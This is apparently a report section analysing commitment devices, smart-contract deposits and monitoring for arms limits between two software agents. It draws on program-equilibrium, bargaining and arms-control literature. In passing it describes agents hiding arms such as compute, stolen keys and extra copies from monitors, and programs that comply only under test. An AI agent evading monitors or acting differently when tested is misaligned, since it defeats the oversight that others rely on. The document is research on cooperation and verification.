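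The outcome has to be a fixed point, meaning that each agent's arms are what its function prescribes in response to the other's arms. There may be no fixed point. For example, if A commits to doing the same as B and B commits to doing the opposite of A, every combination of arms breaks one of the commitments. Gudmundsson and Hougaard rank this case below every consistent outcome, and Bastianello and Ismail (2021), in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, assume in a similar model that it gives everyone the worst payoff. There may also be several fixed points. For Gudmundsson and Hougaard, a pair of commitments is an equilibrium only if one of its fixed points is the best for both agents and neither agent could do better by changing its own commitment.

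Now suppose that A and B each commit to hold as many arms as the other, up to 50. Every equal pair from 0 to 50 is consistent with both commitments. If both hold G, each nets 100 − G, so zero is the best level for both. Gudmundsson and Hougaard show that we only need to check commitments to a fixed level of arms to see whether B could gain by committing to something else.

| B commits to hold | A holds in reply | A nets | B nets |
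|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 1 | 99 | 99 |
| 25 | 25 | 75 | 75 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 75 | 50 | 30 | 45 |

One unit of arms gives B 199 when A is simply unarmed, but only 99 when A has made a matching commitment. Since B would get more than 99 with no arms, it has no reason to arm. The same holds for A, so mutual disarmament is an equilibrium.

Matching is also safe, as Gudmundsson and Hougaard define the term. A reaction function is safe if, whatever the other player does, it yields at least as much as the player could guarantee itself with a fixed action. If neither agent can hold more than 50, A can guarantee itself 50 units by arming with 50, and matching never leaves A with less than 50 units either. So A takes no extra risk by offering to match B instead of arming outright. A promise to stay unarmed whatever B does would not be safe, since B could take everything.

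To put this into practice, Gudmundsson and Hougaard propose a smart contract that collects everyone's commitments and deposits, computes a fixed point and carries it out. The programmer would need to choose carefully which fixed point it computes. Applying the two matching rules repeatedly leaves both agents at zero if they start there, but at 50 if they start at 50.

Their main application is investment, where the contract itself pays the money out of escrow. A contract has less control over arming. It could hold each agent's arms budget and release it according to the rule, but B might buy arms with other money. A would then have to notice and arm in time, and matching does not protect A if B can arm and attack before A responds.

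With more agents, details such as rounding become important. Suppose four agents share the 200 units, arms come in whole units, and each agent matches the average of the others. If one agent holds one unit and the rest hold none, the average for each of the others to match is a third of a unit. If they round down, they stay unarmed and the armed agent nets 199. If they round up, all four hold one unit and each nets 49, which is less than the 50 each would have if all stayed unarmed. Gudmundsson and Hougaard find a similar result for contributions to a public good, where players should round down, towards the less generous figure.

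### Seeing only part of the other program

Tennenholtz assumes that each program can read the other in full, as do Critch and colleagues. Duclaux and colleagues ask what happens when it can't. In their model, a program receives a probability for each program it might be facing. They measure transparency as the share of uncertainty about the other program's identity that this information removes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

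One of their theorems concerns undetectable deviations. Suppose A can always change what its program does without changing anything B's program observes. B's program then can't reward A for staying unarmed or punish it for arming. If the same is true of B and each owner submits a single program, the only stable outcomes are those of the original game. For A and B, that means 50 units of arms each.

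B might run A's program on a list of test cases. A's owner could write a program that stays unarmed in those cases and arms in all others. Testing would deter this only if the program could not distinguish the tests from the real encounter.

For the cases in between, Duclaux and colleagues study eight programs for the prisoner's dilemma, including the two proof-seeking ones. Each program cooperates if the probability that it faces a program it would cooperate with reaches a set level, called its caution. They find that full cooperation becomes possible at a sharp threshold of transparency. With caution at 0.8 and information based on how the programs behave, every equilibrium is mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but a fully cooperative equilibrium appears at 0.48. With caution at 0.5, the threshold falls to 0.14, or to 0.07 if the information is based on the similarity of the source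 code. Programs that require certainty need full transparency. In simulations where successful programs spread, all populations at or above the threshold, and none below it, ended in full cooperation.

These numbers come from eight programs in one game, so we can't use them to estimate how much A and B would need to see of each other. A mistake also does less harm in the prisoner's dilemma than in the ratio-form contest, where an agent can lose the whole prize by making just one. This risk would favour high caution, which would require more transparency.

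The results for each pair of programs are unusually reliable, because Duclaux and colleagues checked them in Lean, software that verifies every step of a mathematical proof. Two pairings among the eight remain open and depend on whether a program can prove that another program's search failed, using a proof no longer than the limit on that search. The thresholds above assume that it can't. If it can, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but no longer through a single threshold. The thresholds and simulations are numerical calculations based on the pairwise results, not theorems.

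### Too many possible bargains

All these devices make peace possible, but none makes it the only equilibrium. If A's program always arms, B should arm too, so mutual arming remains an equilibrium even when each can read the other's whole program. In Duclaux and colleagues' simulations with their main set of programs, every population moved away from mutual defection when transparency was full. But A and B may meet only once, which leaves no time for better programs to spread.

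The devices also support very unequal bargains. Suppose A commits to hold 0.07 units of arms if B holds 0.03, and 50 otherwise, while B commits to hold 0.03 if A holds 0.07, and 50 otherwise. A then nets about 140 and B about 60, with almost no waste. B can't gain by choosing another level of arms, because A would then hold 50 units and B would net at most 50. Both commitments are safe, so safe play rules out only bargains that leave an agent with less than 50.

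If the agents can threaten to hold more arms, A can demand even more. Suppose A commits to hold 0.09 if B holds 0.01, and 200 otherwise. If A holds 200, B's best reply is to stay unarmed and get nothing, whereas B gets about 20 by accepting A's terms.

With four or more players, Gudmundsson and Hougaard find that commitments can support any outcome, including absurd ones, as do Bastianello and Ismail. The players can arrange their commitments so that any change by one of them leaves no consistent outcome. Gudmundsson and Hougaard call their construction highly artificial and prefer to look for rules that people could sensibly adopt. In their two-player investment games, for example, matching is the only rule of the form "more if you do more" that does at least as well as following whatever rule everyone else shares. Matching treats both agents alike, so it is an obvious choice when they are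 alike. When one is much more productive than the other, they may well disagree about which rule is fair, and reading each other's code won't resolve that disagreement.

### Threats and races to commit

A's threat to hold 200 units would not normally be believable, because carrying it out would leave A with nothing even if B stayed unarmed. Once B had refused, A would prefer to back down. A can't do that if the threat is written into a program that can't be changed.

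*Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) models a smart contract as a way for a player to rule out some of its own future moves. In one example, the first player's best contract commits it to a disaster for both players unless the second player chooses the option in which the second player loses one unit and the first gains one. The paper also shows that working out the result is computationally intractable in general when many contracts can refer to one another. Owners may therefore be unable to predict the results of their own contracts.

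The matching commitment is a partial defence. If B has already committed to match up to 50, A gains nothing by threatening. Holding 200 units against B's 50 would give A 160 units of the prize, a net loss of 40, and A does best by staying unarmed. But this works only if B commits first. If A has already made its threat, B does better to accept 20 than to match and lose 10.

Both agents therefore have a reason to commit quickly. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach note that the option to deploy a contract first never hurts a player, because the player can always deploy an empty one. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, worries that agents who care only about consequences will want to commit as early as possible, and that commitments made too soon can be disastrous. Suppose A and B each rush to demand 180 of the 200 units and threaten to hold 200 units of arms otherwise. Both commitments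 can be kept only if each agent holds 200 units of arms. Each then gets half the prize but has a net loss of 100, whereas without any commitments it would have netted 50.

A smart contract could remove the advantage of speed by collecting sealed commitments from both agents and opening them together. It would not stop both agents from making extreme demands or affect commitments they had already made elsewhere. A compulsory delay could let each agent withdraw its commitment after seeing the other's, but agents might then race to exploit the rules of the delay. The forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that superintelligent systems would not have a problem with commitment races. Its author then found a potentially fatal flaw, and now claims only that the post's method might stop a small overlap between demands from escalating.

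### Making a clash less costly

Agents who can't agree on a division might still agree to reduce the harm their disagreement would cause. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to a game, or to the programs that play it, that leaves every party at least as well off as it would have been otherwise. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) shows that one can sometimes establish this without knowing which equilibrium the players would have reached.

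For example, the owners of A and B could tell their agents to contest the prize with tokens instead of arms. The prize is divided in proportion to tokens, just as it would be with arms. Tokens are free, but each agent is told to treat a token as if it cost one unit. The agents' incentives are therefore unchanged, and they should play as they would have with arms. If they would have armed with 50 each, each owner now gets 100 instead of 50. If they would have armed with 200 each, each owner gets 100 instead of losing 100. If A would have won the larger share of the prize, 140 to 60, it still does, so A has no reason to refuse.

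This assumes that the agents play both games in the same way. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states this assumption formally for games with the same structure. The owners must also keep their word. A's owner would be tempted to tell its agent that tokens are really free, and whoever did badly in the token contest could buy real arms and take everything. To address this, the paper uses commitments that others can verify afterwards. For A and B, that would still mean binding themselves not to arm.

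*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) builds the improvement into the programs through renegotiation. When two programs that both allow renegotiation would otherwise reach a wasteful outcome, they switch to one that is better for both. The choice of that outcome affects how the agents bargain. Suppose every clash between A and B became an even split of 100 each. B, which might otherwise have accepted 60, could then demand 140 and be sure of getting at least 100. If A expected B to give in without that guarantee, A would refuse to renegotiate on those terms.

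### Harm to outsiders

A commitment that benefits both parties may harm everyone else. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of sellers who promise to match their competitors' prices. A seller who cuts its price then gains no customers from its rivals, so charging the monopoly price becomes the best strategy for all of them. The promise works like the matching rule for arms, but it suppresses competition that benefited customers.

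The same could happen with arms. Suppose the 200 units belong to a third agent, C, and A and B have been too busy fighting each other to take them. An agreement between A and B would save them 100 units of arms, but C would lose all 200 of its units. Bastianello and Ismail propose a stricter kind of equilibrium, in which no group of players can all gain by changing their commitments together. If C were a party to the agreement, such an equilibrium would protect it against a side deal between A and B that benefited them both, but one does not always exist. If C is not a party, it has to rely on anyone being able to read a smart contract on a public ledger. That might give C time to arm, which would use up some of the resources A and B had saved.

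## How large a deposit would hold agents to an arms limit?

A deposit can hold A and B to an arms limit if each agent would lose more by breaking the limit than it would gain, allowing for the chance that nobody notices. Unlike programs that respond to each other, a deposit can work even if the agents can neither see enough of each other's code nor react in time to each other's arms.

### From deposit to payout

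Suppose A and B agree to hold at most 12.5 units of arms each and to split the 200 units evenly. With a smart contract, they could proceed as follows:

1. They write the contract. It states the arms limit, the division of the prize, the deposits, the end date, and whose reports about arms the code will accept.
2. Each agent sends its deposit to the contract. If only one deposit arrives by the deadline, the code returns it and there is no agreement.
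3. Until the end date, a monitor checks both agents' arms. The monitor could be a person, a program or a piece of hardware.
4. If the monitor reports that both agents complied, the code refunds both deposits. If the contract also holds the prize, the code pays out the agreed split.
5. If the monitor reports that A broke the limit, the code refunds B and sends A's deposit to whoever the contract names, which might be B, a third party or nobody.

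The contract also needs a rule for when no report arrives. If the code refunds everyone, a cheat can keep its deposit just by blocking the report, but if the code confiscates the deposits, honest agents lose theirs whenever the monitor breaks down. Mamageishvili and Schlegel's *Optimal Smart Contracts with Costly Verification* (2019) puts the burden of proof on the party that claims to have complied. In the file sale it studies, the contract sometimes requires the seller to prove that it sent the file, and a seller who can't gets no money.

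They also point out that the parties to a smart contract can leave at any time and that the code can destroy money but can't create it, so every payment has to come out of the parties' initial deposits.

### Hostages

A deposit secures a promise with money, as rulers once secured theirs by exchanging hostages. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, groups hostages with the custom of drinking wine from the same glass, and with gangs that meet in places so public that neither could escape after massacring the other. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* explains why anyone would accept such exposure voluntarily. Textbooks list the right to be sued among the legal privileges of companies, and a company that nobody could sue would find it hard to borrow money or sign a contract. An AI agent that no court can reach has the same problem, and a deposit is a way round it.

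*Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) distinguishes credible commitments, reciprocal acts that safeguard a relationship, from credible threats, unilateral attempts to pre-empt an advantage. Two agents who each post a deposit to back an arms limit are making a commitment in this sense, whereas A's promise to hold 200 units of arms unless B accepts a tenth of the prize is a threat.

A deposit of money is easier to value than a human hostage. Schelling notes that a king who sends his daughter to an enemy's court may be unable to convince the enemy that he doesn't secretly dislike her. With money, B knows the amount, so it has a much better idea of what A stands to lose. But A may still care less about its deposit than B thinks, for example if A is spending someone else's money. The survey *Commitments by Hostage Posting* adds that hostages can also signal intentions. An agent that means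 to cheat expects to lose its deposit more often than an honest one does, so its willingness to post a large one is some evidence that it intends to comply.

Economists have applied the same idea to hold-up, where one party makes an investment it can't easily undo and the other then demands better terms. *Can Blockchain Solve the Hold-up Problem in Contracts?* (Holden and Malani, 2019) discusses a famous case in which a company hired fishermen in San Francisco for $50 each for the season, plus two cents a fish, and took them to Alaska, where they refused to work for less than $100 plus the two cents. Disarming exposes B in much the same way, because once B has no arms, A can demand more than half the prize.

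Holden and Malani propose an automatic penalty that neither the parties nor a court can cancel. They imagine a machine full of cash that burns the money if its owner breaks a promise or if anyone tries to switch the machine off. They argue that a smart contract does the same thing more cheaply.

### The size of the deposit

Schelling observes that a penalty smaller than the gain from a breach is just a loss that a party would impose on itself. For an arms limit, the gain can be calculated from the ratio-form contest. The calculation below is original to this report and assumes that B holds exactly the limit, g, and can't re-arm in time.

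A's best reply to g is √(200g) − g units of arms, which nets it 200 − 2√(200g) + g. If A complies, it nets 100 − g. The gain from cheating is the difference:

100 + 2g − 2√(200g) = 2(√50 − √g)²

An agent loses its deposit only if the monitor catches it breaking the limit, so the deposit times the chance of detection must be at least as large as the agent's gain from breaking it. The deposit can equal the gain if detection is certain, but must be at least twice the gain if the chance of detection is 50 per cent.

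| Arms limit | Each nets if both comply | Best arms for a cheat | Gain from cheating | Deposit if detection is 50% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | just above 0 | 100 | 200 |
| 2 | 98 | 18 | 64 | 128 |
| 12.5 | 87.5 | 37.5 | 25 | 50 |
| 18 | 82 | 42 | 16 | 32 |
| 32 | 68 | 48 | 4 | 8 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

Allowing a few arms reduces the required deposit much faster than it reduces the saving. A limit of 12.5 units keeps three quarters of the saving from full disarmament but needs only a quarter of the deposit. The deposit can be smaller because a tiny amount of arms wins the whole prize against an unarmed rival, whereas A needs 37.5 units to win even three quarters of it from a rival with 12.5.

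Mamageishvili and Schlegel derive a similar rule for their file sale. If the seller would save one unit by not sending the file, and the contract requires proof with probability α, the deposits must total at least 1/α plus the cost of the proof.

The table assumes that fighting destroys nothing. If a fight would destroy 40 per cent of the prize, A would lose by attacking a rival with 12.5 units, and could gain only about 8 units by arming and then demanding a better settlement. No deposit would be needed if B could always see A's arms and match them before the contest.

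Other conditions require a larger deposit. If victory would let A eliminate B and take every later prize, the deposit has to outweigh all of those prizes too. The agents may also misjudge the prize. If they set a deposit of 100 for a prize of 200 that turns out to be worth 2,000, a cheat could gain 1,000. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) warns that monitoring and penalties fall short when payoffs are occasionally enormous, and cites a loss of $20 million from commitments with lopsided payoffs.

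When cheating is hard to detect, the required deposit can exceed the harm that cheating does. With full disarmament and a 50 per cent chance of detection, each agent must deposit 200 units, though a victim would lose only 100. Courts often refuse to enforce penalties that exceed the damage. Holden and Malani argue that courts could do little about this one, since no court can reverse a transfer on the ledger. The code could also increase the penalty by any damages that a court awarded the cheat. They admit that a government might ban such contracts, but think this unlikely.

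### What the agents can afford

An agent can't deposit more than it has. Suppose each agent has only 50 units, the amount it would spend on arms without an agreement. If cheating is certain to be detected, an agent can hold about 5.6 units of arms and deposit the other 44.4, which is just enough to deter it from cheating. If the chance of detection is 50 per cent, the lowest limit that 50 units can cover is 18, with a deposit of 32. Each agent then nets 82 instead of 50.

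Locked money also can't buy arms. If A had only 50 units and no credit, then after depositing 32 and buying 18 units of arms it would have nothing left to cheat with, and nobody would need to watch it. That assumption is rarely safe, because A's owner can send more money, and A can promise a lender part of the prize it expects to seize. Holden and Malani suggest that parties could borrow against their locked assets so the money isn't idle. That makes sense for a supply contract, but in an arms agreement the loan could pay for the arms.

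Agents with little money could also divide the bargain into small steps. Schelling describes two parties who will each give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Neither trusts the other with the whole sum, but they can take turns making small contributions, so that neither risks more than one contribution at a time. If A and B could split the 200 units into ten lots of 20 and settle them one at a time, neither could gain more than 10 by cheating on a single lot. If detection were certain and prompt, the same deposit of 10 could secure each lot in turn. Dividing the bargain would fail if the arms that A bought for the first lot could also win it the other nine.

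Locking up a deposit is costly even for agents with plenty of money, who lose what they could have earned with it, may have to pay interest on it, and bear the risk that the currency loses value. Mamageishvili and Schlegel therefore think huge penalties are impractical, even if nobody ever has to pay them. More frequent inspection allows a smaller deposit, and in their model the best inspection rate rises with the cost of capital and falls with the cost of inspecting.

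The same trade-off applies to A and B. Suppose that locking up a deposit for the length of the agreement costs 1 per cent of its value, and that an inspection costs one unit and always catches a cheat. With a limit of 12.5, the cheapest arrangement is to inspect each agent with a probability of one half and require a deposit of 50 from each. Inspection then costs an average of half a unit per agent and the deposit another half, so each agent nets 86.5. Full disarmament is better still at these prices. If each agent is always inspected and deposits 100, enforcement costs two units per agent and leaves each with 98.

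A limit as high as 12.5 units therefore makes sense mainly for agents who can't raise a large deposit. A high cost of locking up money justifies allowing only a few arms. If that cost were 10 per cent and the chance of detection were 50 per cent, the agents would do best with a limit of about four units.

### False alarms

Large deposits are risky for honest agents because monitors will sometimes accuse them wrongly. Suppose a monitor catches a cheat half the time but also accuses an honest agent one time in ten. Cheating then raises the chance of losing the deposit by only 40 percentage points instead of 50, so deterring it takes a larger deposit, which honest agents will sometimes lose.

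| Chance that an honest agent loses its deposit | Deposit with a limit of 0 | Each nets | Deposit with a limit of 12.5 | Each nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | 100 | 50 | 87.5 |
| 10% | 250 | 75 | 62.5 | 81 |
| 20% | 333 | 33 | 83 | 71 |

These figures apply when neither agent receives the forfeited money. With false alarms at 10 per cent, the agents do better with a limit of 12.5 than with full disarmament. At 20 per cent, full disarmament is worse for them than no agreement.

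An agent may also break the limit by accident, for example by renting extra computing time for an ordinary job. Holden and Malani list sensitivity to honest mistakes among the weaknesses of smart contracts, since a company that emails a draft offer by accident could trigger a penalty. They don't know whether their own mechanisms would survive such errors, but they hope, based on some empirical work, that small mistakes do little harm.

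If the arms limit is above zero, smaller breaches can carry smaller fines. With a limit of 12.5 and certain detection of breaches, the first extra unit of arms gains a cheating agent a little under three units, and each further unit gains it less. A fine of three units for every unit over the limit, up to a maximum of 25, would therefore deter any breach, and an agent that went over by one unit by mistake would lose three units instead of 25. This can't work with a limit of zero, because the first hundredth of a unit wins the whole prize.

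### Who gets the money?

Paying the forfeited deposit to the victim seems fair, but it would reward false accusations. If A breaks a limit of 12.5 units by arming with 37.5, B ends up with 37.5 instead of 87.5, so a deposit of 50 would exactly cover B's loss. B could also gain 50 units by getting an honest A convicted. To discourage this, the contract could require B to post a bond with any accusation and forfeit it if the accusation fails. If one in ten false accusations succeeded, a bond of six units would make them unprofitable.

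Holden and Malani would send penalties to third parties, because a party to the agreement that stands to collect them has distorted incentives. Their code would transfer the money to randomly generated accounts and then publish the keys, which they compare to announcing that there is a pile of cash on a street corner.

B then has no reason to accuse A falsely, but it also has little reason to report a real breach. If the contract relied on B's word, A could arm, pay B ten units for its silence, and keep the rest of its deposit. To prevent this, Holden and Malani propose giving the code access to both parties' accounts and messages so that it can penalise side deals, though they concede that it could not monitor conversations in person.

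Mamageishvili and Schlegel also consider a contract in which the buyer reports whether the file arrived and the seller can be required to provide proof. The threat of inspection is enough to keep both sides honest. But if the contract never inspects, there are also equilibria in which the seller doesn't send the file. This suggests that a contract between A and B could rely mostly on their reports about each other, as long as there is a real chance that someone independent will check.

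### Unequal agents

Agents that agree on an unequal split need unequal deposits. Suppose a contract bars both agents from arming and gives A 140 units and B 60. A could gain 60 by seizing the whole prize and B could gain 140, so those are the deposits they need if violations are certain to be detected. The agent with the worse terms has to post more, and may well be the poorer one. Sun and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which one agent learned to propose contracts that gave it nearly all the gains from cooperation. If A got 190 units and B 10, B would need a deposit of 190, so very one-sided contracts may be impossible to secure.

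The deposit needed also depends on what arms cost each agent. If arms cost B half as much as they cost A, then at a limit of 12.5 units B gains about 42 from cheating and A gains 25. A platform that offered only a standard deposit of 30 would restrain A but not B, so A would be unwise to sign. Schelling gives a similar example with threats, in which a penalty below three helps neither player, one between three and four helps only one of them, and one above four helps both.

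### Locking up the prize

If the agents can put the prize itself into the contract before either of them arms, neither can seize it in a contest. The code holds the 200 units until the end date and then pays 100 to each agent. A could still use its arms to attack the ledger or whoever holds B's keys.

Each agent's share can then serve as its deposit, because the code can withhold the share from an agent that breaks the limit. In some of Mamageishvili and Schlegel's best contracts, the seller likewise deposits nothing, because it doesn't want to lose the payment that the buyer has already put into the contract.

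Agents may not need to deposit anything of their own if the contract holds part of the prize. Suppose it holds two thirds of the 200 units and forbids both agents to arm. By arming slightly, A could seize all 67 units outside the contract, 33 more than its half of them. If caught, it would lose its own 67 units inside the contract. With a 50 per cent chance of detection, the expected loss is also 33, so A gains nothing by cheating. If the contract held only half the prize, detection would have to be certain to deter cheating.

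Digital currency suits this arrangement best, since it exists only as entries on a ledger. Holden and Malani point out that giving a contract access to view a bank account isn't enough, because the code can't pay a tenant's rent with money she leaves in the bank. Computing time or access to a database might also qualify, if the company that provides it agrees to follow the ledger. Land and machines are harder to use, because code can't remove an occupier after transferring the title. Trade secrets don't qualify once both agents have copies. The agents also can't deposit something that neither of them has yet, such as a customer they are both trying to win.

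Owners also lose more by locking up some assets than others. They lose some interest on locked currency, but locked servers would produce nothing unless the contract let somebody run them.

The protection ends when the code pays out. Once A and B have each received 100 units in ordinary accounts, there are again 200 units to fight over. Paying in instalments helps for a while, since an agent that attacks can lose whatever it has not yet received, but this deterrent is gone once the last instalment is paid. To prevent attacks after that, the agents would need accounts too well defended to be worth attacking, or deposits that stay locked as long as either agent has something worth taking.

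## What would have to be monitored, and how precisely?

The size of the deposits needed to hold A and B to an arms limit depends on how likely a monitor is to catch cheating. Monitoring is simple in the contest model because arms come in identical units that have no other use. But software agents would have several kinds of arms, most of which also have peaceful uses.

### What counts as arms

For a software agent, arms would include computing time, knowledge of flaws in other programs, access rights such as passwords and keys, extra copies of the agent, and hired help from people or other agents. The table gives a rough judgement of how hard each would be to monitor.

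| Arms | Can a monitor count them? | Can it tell them from productive use? | Can an agent hide them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing time | Yes, where a provider meters it | Rarely, since the same chips do both jobs | Fairly easily, by renting elsewhere under another name |
| Software flaws | Their number, but not their worth | Rarely, since defenders also look for flaws in order to fix them | Very easily, since a flaw fits in a few lines of text |
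| Access rights | Yes, if the system that grants them keeps a list | Sometimes, if the agent's job clearly doesn't need them | Easily, if it has stolen or copied the keys |
| Extra copies | Running copies, through the computers they use | Rarely, since a copy can switch tasks at once | Very easily as stored files, less easily while running |
| Hired help | Only through payments the monitor can see | Sometimes, from the terms of the job | Easily, if payment comes later out of the winnings |

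These items have no common unit. A contract could measure arms by their cost, as the contest model does, but A might get lucky and find, in five minutes, a flaw that gives it access to all of B's accounts. A limit on spending would then not cover most of A's strength.

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, examined how the peaceful uses of 24 military technologies affected attempts to control them. They ask how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian use, and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. When the uses look alike, monitors need to see more, but if the technology is also widely used, seeing more reveals other secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone", and put cyber weapons, drones and modern space technology in it. States reached almost no agreements on such technologies, and the one exception, the Biological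 Weapons Convention, had major problems with verification. Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to be in the dead zone too.

Most of the arms in the table probably belong there as well, but the way an owner deploys a technology can make its uses easier to distinguish. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because the Soviet space programme and missile force used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos while space rockets still used well-known launch pads, and the Americans stopped demanding inspections. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes this change in the American position to better spy satellites. The owners of A and B could separate uses in a similar way by running each agent's ordinary work on declared machines that have no reason to contact the other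 agent's systems. Any contact would then be suspicious, but this arrangement would not reveal undeclared machines.

A contract could also limit productive and hostile uses together. Coe and Vaynman note that the powers between the world wars could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. This would have made violations easier to see but might have harmed the economy too much. A and B could similarly cap all computing time.

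Vaynman and Volpe suggest policing behaviour instead of capability where the technology is too hard to monitor. The contract would fine A for breaking into B's accounts, whatever A had used to do it. If the expected fine were larger than the gain, neither agent would have much reason to buy arms. But the contract could impose the fine only after the damage was done, and someone would have to identify the attacker. The contract would also have to deal with threats, which may leave no record.

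### The gain from hiding one unit

Suppose A and B agree on a limit of g units each. B holds exactly g, and A secretly holds e units more. A's winnings rise from 100 to 200(g + e)/(2g + e), and the extra arms cost it e. Its gain is therefore

100e / (2g + e) − e

This calculation is original and, like the one for deposits, assumes the ratio form and a fight that destroys nothing. It applies to violations too small for the monitor to notice. A larger deposit does not deter these, because the agent never loses it.

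| Arms limit | Gain from hiding 0.1 units | Gain from hiding 1 unit | Gain from hiding 5 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9 | 99 | 95 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 19 | 51 |
| 12.5 | 0.3 | 2.8 | 12 |
| 32 | 0.06 | 0.5 | 2.2 |

An agent that hides one unit of arms gains 99 under full disarmament and about 2.8 under a limit of 12.5. Under full disarmament, hiding even 0.1 units gains 99.9, so the monitor would have to find every trace of arms. With a positive limit, it can miss a little. To keep the gain from hidden arms below three, it would have to detect hidden amounts as small as about 0.13 units when the limit is 2, one unit when the limit is 12.5, and 7.5 units when the limit is 32.

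Coe and Vaynman similarly argue that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because cheating on the higher limit has a smaller effect on the balance of power.

Poor monitoring does less harm to a ban if both agents cheat equally. If each hides one unit, each nets 99, more than the 87.5 that an honest agent gets under a limit of 12.5. But one agent may be much better at hiding arms. Suppose A can hide five units and B only half a unit. Under a ban, A wins 91 per cent of the prize and B nets about 18, far less than the 50 it would get with no agreement. If they hide the same amounts on top of a limit of 12.5, B nets 72. An agent that doubts its own ability to cheat should prefer a positive limit to a ban.

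The need for near-perfect monitoring comes from the ratio form. Under Hirshleifer's difference form, with k at 0.04, hiding one unit of arms gains A only about one unit, even if the rival is unarmed. A could gain at most about 27 units by cheating, and to do so it would have to hide 44 units, which a monitor is more likely to notice than one.

A ban also has the practical advantage that a single forbidden item proves a breach. Under a limit of 12.5 units, the monitor has to count everything and decide how many units each item is worth. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) argues that rivals who reach an understanding without formal talks need simple, all-or-nothing limits. They can recognise a rule against any use of nuclear weapons much more easily than a rule limiting their number or size. A and B can write a number into their contract,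 so they need simple limits less, but they would still have to agree on how to count a password.

### Why a disarmed world may be unstable

In the same essay, Schelling argues that total disarmament does not prevent later arms races. He thinks a race that starts from a low level might be more violent, because an advantage is easier to gain when both sides have few arms.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling supposes that a country needs 100 missiles to survive a surprise attack so that it can retaliate, and that each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one missile. To leave fewer than 100, the attacker needs just over 200 missiles if the country has 200, more than 800 if it has 400, and more than 2,400 if it has 800. Under a treaty with the same limit for both sides, a cheater would therefore have to hide very few extra missiles if the limit were 200, but more than 1,600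 if it were 800.

Half a century later, Schelling (2009) asked in *A world without nuclear weapons?* what would happen in a disarmed world if a major war seemed likely. Governments would still know how to build the bomb, so the important question would be how many weapons each could produce and how soon. Schelling thought enough plutonium for one bomb would fit in his refrigerator's freezer. He expected perhaps a dozen countries to keep plans for rapid rearmament and to prepare attacks on one another's facilities. The first to get a few weapons could coerce the others or attack them before they caught up, so every crisis would start a race to rearm.

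This problem could be worse for software agents, because they can rent computers and start new copies within minutes. A and B might both be unarmed at noon and armed by one o'clock. A contract that sets the limit at zero would therefore also have to cover the means of arming quickly, such as stored copies and standing accounts with computing providers. Agents need many of these for ordinary work.

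A reply from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that Schelling exaggerates the temptation to rearm. In its view, governments would have plans to rearm but would weigh the costs before using them, and the great powers would already have better relations in a world that had managed to disarm. A and B may be strangers who want a contract because they have no such relationship, but the risk of losing a deposit would add to the cost of rearming. The deposit has to be held where whoever wins the race to rearm can't take it.

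### Catching a breach in time

Monitoring has to be timely as well as accurate. Suppose the limit is 12.5 units and A secretly arms with 37.5, expecting to net 112.5. If B finds out before the contest and can respond, its best reply is to arm with about 49 units. A then nets about 49, less than the 87.5 it would have got by complying. Early detection can therefore deter cheating without a deposit.

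If the evidence arrives after the contest, A can still lose its deposit, as long as the contract has not yet returned it. Late detection is enough when the deposit covers everything A could gain. If A can afford only a small deposit, or if A's victory would eliminate B and win all the later prizes too, the monitor has to catch A before it uses its advantage.

The faster A can arm, the harder it is to catch in time. Suppose a monitor has a 10 per cent chance each day of noticing an agent that has started to arm. If A needs 30 days to arm and attack, the monitor has a 96 per cent chance of catching it first, but if A needs only a week, the chance falls to 52 per cent. If A needs only an hour, an inspection at a random moment each day would catch it about 4 per cent of the time. Monitoring would then have to be nearly continuous, or the contract would have to slow the attack down. A one-day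 delay on large withdrawals, for example, would give B time to respond before its money was gone.

When time is short, monitors also need positive evidence of compliance. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling imagines American and Soviet forces moving towards war because each has misread the other's precautions. Both would like to withdraw, but neither can do so safely without proof that the other is withdrawing too. Ordinary inspection relies mostly on finding no violations over a long period, but here there might be only hours. Each side would have to show what its forces were doing, for example by flying its bombers where the other's radar could see them. Schelling therefore recommends building more inspection capacity than an agreement normally needs.

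A and B could similarly arrange in advance to show each other, at any moment, what all their declared machines were running. Both would have a strong reason to use the arrangement during a false alarm, but it would do little to reassure an agent that suspected the other of having undeclared machines.

### What inspection gives away

Monitoring can also make an agent less safe. An inspector who confirms that a military base has no forbidden weapons may learn how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman call this the trade-off between transparency and security, and think it is the main reason arms control is so rare.

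In one model of arms control, one state may arm in secret, and a second may respond by arming or going to war. The first state can open itself to monitoring, which makes cheating easier to detect but may also improve the second state's prospects in a conflict. A deal has to reveal enough to make cheating unprofitable, but not so much that the second state would rather attack than keep the deal. If deterring cheating takes more openness than is safe, no deal is possible. If monitoring did not improve the second state's prospects in a conflict, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat, and the monitoring would never need to be perfect.

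Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in three different settings, whose arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow its government. In the early 1930s Britain opposed inspections that would have shown how low its stocks of war material were, because France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it.

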